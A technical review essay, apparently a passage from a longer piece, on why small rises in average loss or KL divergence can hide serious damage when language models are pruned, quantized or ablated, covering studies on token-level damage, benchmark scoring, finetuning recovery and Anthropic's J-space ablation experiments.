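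| 5% | 1.16 nats | 28% |
| 1% | 5.8 nats | 0.3% |

In a 300-token solution to an arithmetic problem, the answer may take up three tokens, or one percent of the text. A model could lose the ability to produce the answer and still predict the other 297 tokens as well as before.

The table shows what is possible for a given average rise in loss, which may be far from what usually happens. It assumes that the loss rises equally on the chosen tokens and stays the same on all others. If the loss decreases on some of the other tokens, it can rise even more on the chosen ones without changing the average.

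Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReCal*, measured how unevenly the damage falls across tokens. They removed about 25 percent of the parameters of Qwen3-8B by deleting neurons from its MLP blocks, then ran both the intact and pruned models over solutions that the intact model had written. At each token they computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. Within each solution, the worst-hit fifth of the tokens accounted for 81.5 to 82.9 percent of the total KL divergence, depending on the pruning method. The figures were nearly the same for a second model with 4 billion parameters.

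The most damaged fifth of tokens will always have more than 20 percent of the damage, but 80 percent is still a strong concentration. If a rise of 0.058 nats followed this pattern, loss on the worst-hit fifth would rise by 0.24 nats on average, enough to lower the probability of a correct token from 90 to 71 percent, and it would rise much more on some tokens. Jiang and colleagues' result shows how damage is spread across tokens, but it isn't a case where the average looked safe, because the overall damage was not small. With Wanda, one of the pruning methods, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 61.4 to 2.2 percent.

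### Small errors over many steps

Damage can also be serious when it falls evenly, if a task needs many correct steps in a row. Suppose a solution has 200 steps and the model gets each one right with a probability of 99.9 percent. It completes the whole solution correctly in 0.999²⁰⁰ = 82 percent of attempts. If an ablation lowers the figure for each step to 99.5 percent, the model succeeds in 0.995²⁰⁰ = 37 percent of attempts. If each step is a single token, the loss on those tokens rises by

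−ln(0.995) + ln(0.999) = 0.004 nats

This is about a fourteenth of the 0.058 nats in the previous example. If the 200 steps are scattered through a solution of 2,000 tokens and the loss on the other tokens doesn't change, the average loss rises by only 0.0004 nats.

The calculation assumes that each step has only one right token, that errors are independent, that the model never corrects a mistake, and that it samples tokens according to their probabilities. A model that always picks the most probable token would be unaffected if the right token's probability fell from 99.9 to 99.5 percent, because that token would still be the most probable. Models that check their own work would do better than the calculation suggests, while others would do worse because one mistake makes the next more likely.

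Work on quantization offers some evidence against compounding. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. It removes no component, but engineers judge it by the same scores as an ablation. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the top token choices of an original and a quantized model at 6,531 positions in responses to 15 prompts. The models agreed at 98.1 percent of positions, and the 124 disagreements were spread roughly evenly through the responses. The paper concludes that quantization errors do not compound over longer sequences.

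That conclusion holds in a limited sense. Both models read the same preceding text at every position, a procedure called teacher forcing, so the quantized model never had to continue from its own different choice. The experiment therefore shows that the rate of disagreement does not grow with the length of the text, but not what happens after the first disagreement. If disagreements were independent and occurred at a constant rate of 1.9 percent, a response of 512 tokens would match the original in full about once in 18,000 attempts. This figure is not an error rate, since many of the differences may be harmless changes of wording, but teacher forcing provides no way to separate those from differences that ruin an answer.

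### Confidence and correctness

Loss also depends on how confident a model is, as well as on whether it is right. Suppose two models each choose between two possible tokens. The first always gives the right token a probability of 60 percent, so it never ranks the wrong token first, and its loss is 0.51 nats. The second gives the right token 99 percent in 95 cases out of 100 and 40 percent in the other five. It is wrong in those five, yet its loss is only 0.055 nats.

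An ablation can lower a model's loss while adding mistakes if it makes the model more confident. It can also raise the loss without changing any of the model's top choices if it makes the model less confident. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) find in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that selecting models by perplexity does not always pick the more accurate one. For perplexity to favour a more confident model, that model's accuracy has to rise by a matching amount.

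They also prove that if a model in a broad class of transformers predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts incorrectly despite giving it very low perplexity. This is a reason not to treat low perplexity as a guarantee of correct predictions. But the proof doesn't establish how common such sequences are in the text people care about, so it gives no estimate of how often an ablation study will go wrong.

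### Average KL divergence

Researchers usually report KL divergence as an average over tokens too, which dilutes damage in the same way. On text sampled from the intact model, the expected rise in loss equals the average KL divergence.

In the earlier case, the probability of one token in a hundred falls from 90 percent to 0.3 percent and the rest do not change. The KL divergence is about 5 nats at the damaged token and 0.05 nats on average. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found a median of 0.108 nats for models with weights rounded to 4 bits. So by average KL, a model that had lost all its answers could look closer to the original than an ordinary 4-bit copy does.

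Averaging over ordinary prompts dilutes the damage further. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in a thousand, and the KL divergence on that prompt rises to 2 nats at every token, the average over all prompts rises by 0.002 nats. A low average on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour rarely seen on them is intact.

The same average KL can also correspond to very different numbers of changed decisions. Felicio compared 19 open models with 802 altered copies and counted how often the most probable token changed. The nine kinds of alteration included pruning, layer removal and random noise in the weights. For a given model and text, the share of changed tokens was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, but the constant of proportionality varied fourfold across models and texts.

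The number of changed decisions at a given average KL divergence varied between texts, mostly because of averaging. Suppose one alteration causes a KL of 0.0025 nats at each of 100 tokens, and another causes 0.25 nats at one of those tokens and none at the rest. Both have the same average. But if the chance of a changed decision at each token grows with the square root of the KL there, the first alteration changes about ten times as many decisions, because 100 × 0.05 is ten times 1 × 0.5. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence, and the same average KL came with fewer changed decisions than on natural text.

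Felicio recommends total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. In the earlier example, where "Rome" falls from 90 to 50 percent and "Paris" rises from 10 to 50, it is 0.4. The share of top choices that changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, so an average of 0.02 meant that about 2 percent had changed. When two compression methods were tested on different models and texts, and differed by at least 10 percent in how many top choices they changed, KL ranked the more disruptive one as milder in 11 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for total variation. Total variation was less reliable on code, where the ratio of changed choices to total variation fell below the expected range for two of the models in a later test.

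Total variation makes the average easier to interpret, but the dilution remains. In the example of the lost answers, total variation would be 0.009, and about 1 percent of the top choices would change. You couldn't tell from either figure that the 1 percent includes every answer. Felicio also notes that agreement with the original model and accuracy on tasks don't always go together.

Measured agreement also depends on which model wrote the text. Jiang and colleagues warn against relying on agreement measured on the pruned model's own output. Once that model starts repeating itself, the intact model may also predict more repetition, so the divergence is low even though the answer has failed. They located the damage by comparing both models on sound solutions written by the intact model.

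### Zeroing 92.2 percent of the expert activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each forward pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent, which sounds like strong evidence that a model can do without most of its neurons. They describe the effect on the model's capabilities as modest.

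Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. Tigges and colleagues wanted to know whether individual neurons are sensible units to study. If a neuron's weak activations make little difference, a researcher can focus on the strong ones, which are easier to describe. They report that neurons have most of their influence at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, and the small rise in loss is good evidence for that.

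The experiment does not show that any fixed part of the model is dispensable. The set of zeroed activations changes with every token, and a neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on the next. Deleting the neurons that were weak in one sentence could remove those that are important for another. The experiment also has to compute all the activations before it can rank them, so the model still benefits from an informed choice of which to zero.

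Removing 92.2 percent of the activations can also remove much less than 92.2 percent of what the neurons write. Suppose 8 neurons out of 100 have an activation of 10 and the other 92 have an activation of 0.5. If the vectors they write are of equal length and at right angles to one another, the 92 weak neurons account for less than 3 percent of the squared length of the total. Zeroing them then changes the residual stream only slightly.

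Tigges and colleagues' paper has a part headed "Restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", which implies that keeping only the strongest activations harmed reasoning. Each neuron in this model multiplies two numbers, a gate and a second value, after the gate passes through a function that shrinks negative inputs almost to zero. "Double-negative" presumably means that both numbers are negative. Their product is then positive but usually small, so a rule that keeps the strongest activations would tend to discard it. If such activations matter for reasoning, the model may need some of its weak activations, and a 2.9 percent rise in loss is an imperfect measure of how much reasoning it has kept.

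Weak activations can carry recognisable information. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Tigges and colleagues' paper accompanies, describes a neuron in a language model that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It adds that the share of neurons with a single function depends partly on how far into the weak activations a researcher looks. Removing the weak responses may leave the main subject intact while weakening its looser associations. This would affect the average loss only where those associations help predict the next token.

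Other experiments that zero weak activations suggest that tolerance depends heavily on the method and the task. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of which reasons at length before it answers. As more activations were set to zero, the reasoning version held up slightly better on GSM8K but fell more sharply on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam. The ablated model wrote longer answers, and more of them ran past the length limit. Measuring loss on a fixed text would not have shown this, because the model does not generate that text.

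*Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) reports a more complete failure with TEAL, an existing method that zeroes weak activations. The paper tests TEAL on four reasoning models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. With half the activations at zero and four prompts in each batch, between 96.4 and 99.2 percent of the answers to a set of mathematics problems ended in loops, with repetition rates of at least 80 percent. In one case the model reached the right value, 11/36, but repeated the same fragment until it hit the length limit and never gave the value as its answer. A different rule for choosing which half to zero produced loops in only 2.2 to 7.4 percent of answers. The percentage of activations removed is therefore a poor guide by itself to whether a model can still write. These results don't show that Goodfire's model would loop, since both the model and the zeroing rule were different.

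#### Replies to the Goodfire result

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a research group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether the sparsity finding holds for other models. The group set the 2.9 percent rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token.

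The group first pointed out that the original percentage excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which is active on every token. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts in each layer, or 7.8 percent, but left the shared expert untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share kept to about 18 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the budget. All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things, and only the first supports the claim that the model did without more than nine tenths of its activations.

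In each of the four dense families the group tested, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number of neurons needed still rose, because the models grew faster than the share fell.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
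| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For explaining a prediction by listing the neurons behind it, the number of neurons matters more than their share, and 286,000 per token is a long list. Part of the increase may come from the loss budget. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9 percent of it is fewer nats (0.058 at a loss of 2.00, compared with 0.087 at a loss of 3.00). The same percentage is therefore a stricter limit for larger models. The budget also applies only to average loss, so two models that stay within it may have kept different abilities.

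In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts the work as careful but asks which prompts and documents it used. One reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tried, and a result from familiar text may not extend to those situations. testingthewaters proposes testing on random strings of words, system prompts, attempts to make a model misbehave, and tokens known to cause strange output, as well as puzzles with newly invented rules, which the model could not have learned in training and would have to work out from the prompt.

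The post has no experiments of its own, so it doesn't show that the result fails on such text. But the request is reasonable because, as the calculations above show, text of these kinds is such a tiny part of an ordinary collection that the model could become much worse at predicting all of it without much effect on the average. A defensible claim would be that, on the text tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B keeps its average loss within 2.9 percent of the original when all but the 320 strongest expert activations per layer are set to zero at each token.

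### Using loss to find the damage

Loss is available for every token, so researchers can learn much more from it by grouping the tokens before taking the average. This takes almost no extra work.

Grouping losses by type of token can reveal which ability an ablation has damaged. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) studies a small set of neurons whose outputs are distributed very differently from a bell curve. The intervention sets the input to a neuron's activation function to zero whenever that input is negative. Doing this to the chosen neurons raised perplexity substantially and sharply reduced scores on two tests of grammar. A control applied the same intervention to many more neurons outside the set, enough to raise perplexity by a matching amount. The control left grammar largely intact but did more harm on a group of tests unrelated to grammar.

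The two ablated models were impaired in different ways but had about the same perplexity, so perplexity could not distinguish them. Measuring loss separately for each type of word could show the difference, because in the model with damaged grammar the extra loss was mainly on the words that give a sentence its structure.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) lists the 50 tokens whose predictions changed least on average, and they include nine of the ten digits and many mathematical symbols. The damage in those models therefore does not seem to fall mainly on numbers, unlike in the worst case of the dilution example. But an average over all occurrences of a digit can still mislead, because many digits in a solution only repeat an earlier number, and the few that the model has to calculate may behave differently. A researcher interested in arithmetic should score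 the calculated digits separately.

Dividing the text by subject helps for similar reasons. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tests compressed language models on financial tasks and compares the results with their perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Ranking the compression methods by perplexity gave the right order for classification but not for numerical questions. GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but consistently did worse on the numerical questions. Every method also harmed numerical answers more than classifications, which a single perplexity figure could not have shown. Loss on worked financial calculations would match the task more closely than loss on Wikipedia, but it would still need checking against actual answers.

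The most direct way to address dilution is to report the worst cases alongside the average. A researcher can state how much the loss rose on the worst-hit 1 percent of tokens, or how often a token that the intact model predicted with 90 percent confidence fell below 50 percent. Even a harmless change makes some predictions much worse by chance, so the researcher also needs to compare these figures with those from random removals of the same size.

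Jiang and colleagues show that identifying the worst-hit tokens can help with pruning. When choosing which neurons to keep, they gave more weight to tokens that a first round of pruning had harmed. With the same number of neurons removed and before any retraining, the pruned Qwen3-8B scored 25.7 percent on AIME, compared with 2.2 percent under the standard method. The weighting can't be credited with all of this gain, because the standard method chose neurons using prompts alone, while the new one also used full solutions written by the intact model.

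Some damage is hard to see even in the worst tokens of a test text, because it affects tokens that seldom occur there. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) counts the tokens in a model's vocabulary that it can no longer output. Llama and Qwen models stored with 8 bits lost hundreds of tokens, while their accuracy stayed within three points of the original and their perplexity within a few points. GPT-2 at 4 bits lost no tokens, although its perplexity rose by orders of magnitude.

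A score on the affected language may not reveal the damage either. In one small Qwen model, storing the final step at 8 bits silenced 550 of the 2,550 Thai tokens, but accuracy on a Thai reading test rose from 32.1 to 35.3 percent. The test is multiple-choice, so the model could answer it without writing any Thai.

Perplexity can also miss changes inside a model. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) compares a model before and after quantization using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into features a person can often name. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) recounts that storing Gemma-2-2B with 7 bits degraded 18.7 percent of its active features even though perplexity improved. A related study of pruning found that how well a feature survives does not necessarily predict how much it matters when ablated, so this result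 need not mean that the model lost 18.7 percent of its abilities. A degraded feature is best treated as a reason to test the model on text where that feature is normally active.

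## Testing reasoning, arithmetic and code after the removal

A small rise in average loss does not show which abilities an ablation has damaged. To claim that a model can still reason or write code, a researcher has to give it problems and grade the answers. How the answers are graded can determine the result, as an experiment with a single exam shows.

### One exam, three ways of scoring

Song and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested each damaged model on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They used two forms of likelihood scoring, one comparing the probabilities of the answer options and the other scoring each answer as a continuation of the question, as well as generation scoring, which grades the answer the model writes. Under both likelihood methods, accuracy fell mainly when one of the earliest layers was missing. Under generation scoring, it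 also fell substantially when a middle or deep layer was missing.

The questions were the same each time, so they can't explain the result. One likely reason is that likelihood scoring is less demanding. The right option can lose most of its probability and still be chosen, as long as it remains more probable than each of the other three. A model that writes its answer has to generate every token leading up to it. Even a model that has forgotten everything gets about the guessing score under likelihood scoring, but it gets zero under generation scoring if it writes nothing the marking program can use.

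Song and colleagues conclude that likelihood scoring underestimates how fragile a pruned model is, and that generation measures this more accurately. Their results support the first conclusion better than the second, because a generation score can also fall when the model gives the right answer in the wrong format.

The same problem affects their comparison between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, deleting certain middle or deep layers caused sharp drops. In Qwen3-8B, the worst deletions lowered the score by more than 50 percentage points, and layers 6, 23 and 35 were among the most damaging to remove. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead of one raised the intact model's score but did not prevent these drops. By contrast, when LLaMA-3.1-8B had to retrieve the value stored under a given key, deleting one of the first few layers lowered the score by up to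 80 points, while deleting any later layer left it almost perfect. HellaSwag, a test of commonsense, showed a similar pattern, with losses of up to 30 points in the early layers and almost none after that.

Song and colleagues infer that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. But they scored retrieval and HellaSwag by likelihood and GSM8K by generation, and their MMLU experiment shows that switching to generation is enough to make deeper layers matter. Their test on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems scored by likelihood, partly separates the effect of the task from that of the scoring method. The damage extended into the middle layers, which suggests that the task makes some difference, but the largest fall in standard accuracy was only 6 points. A cleaner test would also score retrieval by generation, by having the model write out the retrieved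 value.

Song and colleagues also removed single attention heads. In layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, removing any one of a few heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most of the others did little. In an older model, LLaMA-1 7B, removing any one of the most important heads in layer 8 lowered retrieval performance by at most about 5 points. They call the heads in layer 35 reasoning heads. The result is good evidence that GSM8K performance depends on these heads. But the last layer feeds directly into the model's output, and the experiment measured only GSM8K, so the same heads might also be needed for tasks that involve little reasoning, such as writing a shopping list.

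### What finetuning brings back

After deleting layers, engineers usually train the smaller model a little more, a step called finetuning. A test run after finetuning therefore measures what the remaining layers can learn to do.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the layers from four models. In the main comparison, they chose the layers whose output most resembled their input, a method that Men and colleagues introduced. They then trained the pruned model on the intact model's answers to a large set of prompts. The training fitted on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor because it adjusted only a small set of added weights.

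They tested the pruned models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, scored by likelihood, and on four tasks where the model writes its answer. In two of these four, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the model writes short programs, which are run against tests. The table gives each score after pruning and finetuning as a percentage of the intact model's score.

| Model | Multiple choice (average) | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum summaries | Written tasks (average) |
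|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 86.1 | 46.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 87.6 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 6.6 | 42.1 |

All four models kept much more of their multiple-choice score than of their written score. Llama, which did best, kept about 90 percent of its multiple-choice score and 63.4 percent of its written score. Anyone who tested it only on the usual multiple-choice benchmarks would have missed most of the damage.

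These percentages are measured from zero, but random guessing gives a score of 25 on MMLU. Qwen's MMLU score fell from about 74 to 40.4, which is 55 percent of the original. Measured from 25, it kept only 31 percent, slightly less than it kept on GSM8K. Llama's MMLU score barely moved, from about 68 to 66.8, while its GSM8K score fell from 79.3 to 60.1. So Llama did lose more on written answers than on multiple choice, but part of that gap in Qwen comes from measuring from zero.

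The averages for written tasks also combine largely unrelated results, so no single task can stand in for the others. Shrestha and colleagues describe summarisation as relatively robust, and it was in three of the models. Mistral lost almost all of its summarisation score but kept 71.5 percent of its MBPP+ score, although that score was only about 13 percent before the removal. Llama similarly kept 87.1 percent of its GSM8K score but only 3.7 percent of its XSum score when they removed just its last two layers and finetuned it.

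#### Training for the test

A pruned model might do badly at mathematics only because its finetuning data included too little mathematics. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues pruned three models and trained all their remaining weights on GSM8K's training problems, with eight solutions per problem written by the intact model.

| Model | Layers removed | GSM8K score, intact | Just after pruning | Best score during finetuning | Training solutions that were correct |
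|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% | 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 46.1% | not stated | 11.3% | 42.6% |

None of the models regained its original score, even though the table reports each one's best test-set result from any point in training, which inflates the scores. Most of Mistral's training solutions were wrong, so its result is weak evidence of what pruning did, but wrong training solutions don't explain why Qwen and Llama also fell short.

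Both models scored higher in other setups, so these figures are not a ceiling. Llama reached 51.5 percent under the supposedly favourable conditions, training on GSM8K alone, but 60.1 percent in the main experiment, where training used general instructions and adjusted far fewer weights. Mistral reached 28.5 percent when Shrestha and colleagues added reinforcement learning on GSM8K to the general finetuning, though its score later collapsed as that training continued.

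More data helped Qwen on some tasks and hurt it on others. With ten times as much general finetuning data, it kept 53.6 percent of its GSM8K score instead of 32.9 percent. The share it kept fell from 39.8 to 26.1 percent on MBPP+ and from 86.1 to 71.5 percent on XSum, so its average on written tasks hardly changed.

The largest recovery effort that Shrestha and colleagues examined was for Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, a public model made by others. Its developers removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and then trained the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After Shrestha and colleagues finetuned it further, it scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K and 15.3 percent on MBPP+, or 49 and 34 percent of the comparison scores. On simple sums, it remained far below the unpruned model's 58 percent. Minitron lost twice as large a share of its layers as the other models, and its developers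 reported better results after extra training in mathematics and code, which the public version lacks. The results show that a great deal of general training may not restore arithmetic, though Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that restoring it is impossible.

### Fluent text and wrong sums

The simplest explanation for a low score on a written task is that the model can no longer write. Pruned models often repeat themselves, and earlier researchers blamed much of the damage on this. Shrestha and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting single layers from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, without finetuning. They measured the repetition rate and variety of the text, along with scores for mathematics, code and summaries.

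In Qwen and Llama, deleting certain layers made the GSM8K and HumanEval+ scores collapse while the text stayed largely intact. One pruned model was asked how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week at 6 eggs a day each. It set the problem out correctly and in good English, so a check of fluency alone would have missed its arithmetic errors. It wrote that 32 × 6 is 364 (it is 192) and that 364 × 7 is 2,448 (it is 2,548).

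Deleting Mistral's layer 24 had the opposite effect. Repetition rose sharply without a matching fall in task scores, because the model gave a valid answer and then rambled. A fluency check would therefore have rejected a model that could still do the tasks and passed models that could no longer do mathematics. Deleting Qwen's layer 2 damaged both fluency and task performance.

Code can fail in a similarly narrow way. When asked for a function that compares the two ends of a list, a pruned model wrote a sensible program that couldn't run because the expression `arr[n - 1 - i)` opens with a square bracket and closes with a round one. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen made such errors much more common.

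### Does the format explain the losses?

Generation scores may also fall because of how answers are marked. A marking program looks for the final answer in a particular place, and a damaged model may put it somewhere else, add a remark after it or run out of space before reaching it. The model would then get no credit for an ability it still has. Mistral, for example, sometimes wrote malformed markers around its code, which can break the marking even if the code is correct.

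To test calculation separately from writing, Shrestha and colleagues used 200 simple arithmetic problems with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?". They compared the probabilities the model gave to the ten digits as the first answer token, and counted the model as correct if the right digit had the highest probability. The model writes no text in this test, so it can't fail by rambling, stopping too soon or using the wrong layout.

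Deleting single layers near the middle of Llama greatly lowered its score on this test. Removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy across three model families from 72.5 to 29 percent, and finetuning raised it only to 51.1 percent. Both versions of the test were also run on Qwen, one using only the first token and the other using a free-form answer.

| Qwen2.5-7B | First token | Written answer | Difference |
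|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% | 16 points |
| A quarter of the layers removed | 37% | 22% | 15 points |
| Removed, then finetuned | 74% | 59% | 15 points |

Pruning lowered the first-token score by 59 points, from about 96 percent, and the written score fell about as far. If pruning had harmed only the writing, the first-token score would have barely changed, so most of the loss was there before the model wrote anything. At every stage, the model scored 15 or 16 points lower when it had to write the answer. That gap was a larger share of the sums the model could do after pruning, so there was also some extra trouble with writing.

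They found something similar with brackets when they gave Qwen 200 short Python expressions with the last closing bracket missing. Qwen supplied the right bracket in 85 percent of cases when intact, 40 percent after pruning and 49.5 percent after finetuning. If the three kinds of closing bracket were equally common in the test, a model that always added a closing bracket but chose the kind at random would score about 33 percent, not far below the pruned model.

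Shrestha and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sort 100 wrong GSM8K answers from intact Qwen and 100 from the pruned and finetuned version. In 18 of the intact model's answers, but only 6 of the pruned model's, the right answer was there and the marking missed it because of a format or extraction failure.

These are shares of each model's wrong answers, and the pruned model had far more wrong answers. Multiplying each share by the model's error rate gives the number of failures of that kind per 100 problems.

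| Cause of failure, per 100 GSM8K problems | Intact Qwen | Pruned and finetuned |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasoning or set-up | 7.1 | 46.6 |
| Wrong calculation only | 1.5 | 16.2 |
| Both | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Format or extraction | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| All | 10.6 | 70.6 |

Format accounts for about 2 of the 60 points that the model lost, so the objection fails for this model on this test. Shrestha and colleagues correctly stress that calculation errors made up a larger share of the failures after pruning, but about two thirds of the lost points came from wrong reasoning, which an arithmetic test alone would have missed. Wrong reasoning made up the same high share of failures before and after pruning, while the number of such errors rose more than sixfold.

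The first-token test is also limited, because the model has to do every step internally. To answer "(7 + 5) − 6" in one token, it has to work out 12 and then subtract 6 without writing the 12 down. Even intact Llama scored only 60 percent. A model that fails this test may still get the right answer when it can write out the steps. To find out how much a model depends on unwritten steps, researchers would have to remove those steps without changing the rest of the model.

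### Removing the unwritten steps

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic attempted something similar in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They targeted a set of directions in the residual stream that represent words the model is ready to output, whether or not it then outputs them.

They found the directions by asking how a small change in the stream at one layer affects what the model says later. For a vector h at layer ℓ and position t, they computed the effect on the last layer's output at the same position and every later one, then averaged over 1,000 texts:

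J = E[ ∂h(last layer, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J by the matrix that turns the last layer's output into token scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging picks out directions that make the model more likely to say a word across many contexts, instead of in one particular sentence. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be built from a few of these directions.

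The J-space often contains the intermediate results of a calculation. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing out any steps, 21 ranked first about 71 percent of the way through the layers, followed by 42 and then the answer, 49. Each step seems to need its own layers, which is one reason deleting middle layers might break arithmetic done without written steps.

#### What the ablation removed

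Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the stream that lay along the ten most active of these directions at each token position, over a range of layers. They left in place the directions for the ten most likely next tokens in a run without the ablation, to disturb the model's internal steps without preventing it from producing its next word. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

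The experiment removed different things from token to token, as with Goodfire's weak neurons, so it can support a claim about a kind of information but not one about deleting a component.

Heavy ablation reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5 from near-perfect accuracy to near zero on questions that need an unstated middle step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" It disturbed most next-token predictions on ordinary text far less. Gurnee and colleagues then ran fourteen tests.

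| Result | Tests |
|---|---|
| Almost unaffected, even by heavy ablation | MMLU, finding the odd one out, copying answers from a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions, questions with a middle step, translation, writing sonnets |
| Depended on whether the model wrote out its steps | GSM8K, which held up much better with written steps than with a direct answer |

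These results superficially resemble the pattern that Song and colleagues found. The tests on which the model still did well mostly involve choosing among given answers or copying one, while those it failed require it to produce something. But the length of the answer can't explain the difference. The model failed almost completely on questions with a middle step, which need only a word or a number, and on GSM8K its performance fell less on the version that required more writing. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model which writes its steps down no longer has to hold them internally, which fits both results.

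They distinguish automatic processing from flexible reasoning, but the tests don't divide neatly that way. They list recalling a single fact as an automatic task, yet trivia questions were among the failures. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

Some of the failures may have occurred because the ablation spared the most likely next tokens but not the words that the model was planning to use later in the sentence. A model writing a rhyming poem can choose the rhyming word before it starts the line, and removing that word would harm the poem even if the model's reasoning were sound. This could have contributed to the drops in performance on sonnet writing and translation.

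#### Which controls they ran

For the questions with a middle step and for ordinary text, Gurnee and colleagues compared the medium ablation with removing random directions over the same layers. For the fourteen tests, they compared the ablated model only with intact Haiku 4.5, which shows how much performance fell but not whether removing the J-space in particular caused the drop. Performance held up on five of the tests. That rules out a total collapse but not general damage, because hard tasks tend to fail before easy ones whatever a researcher removes.

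Other experiments in the same work are better controlled. One silenced the 1 percent of attention heads in the relevant layers that do most to pass J-space content between positions, and compared this with silencing the same number of random heads in those layers. The model hardly changed on the usual test with ordinary text, where its top next-token choice changed at 5 percent of positions, against 2 percent in the control. But its ability to report a concept planted in its activations fell from 54 to 9 percent, while silencing random heads did not reduce it.

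Fluency and ability separated most clearly in an experiment that swapped directions instead of removing one. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages, so the model's continuations gave no indication that its answers about the passage had changed.

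#### Two replies

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, accept its main interpretation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that most basic capacities stayed intact while tasks needing flexible reasoning were selectively impaired. The translation and trivia results don't fit this summary quite as neatly.

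More usefully, they proposed tests that hold more of the task constant. One was trace conditioning, in which an animal or a person learns to link two stimuli separated by a short gap. Jack Lindsey, who supervised the Anthropic project, then suggested a version for Claude that uses sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. In early results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's prediction of the last word when the gap was long, but not when there was no gap. Both cases require a one-word answer, so the answer's format can't explain the difference.

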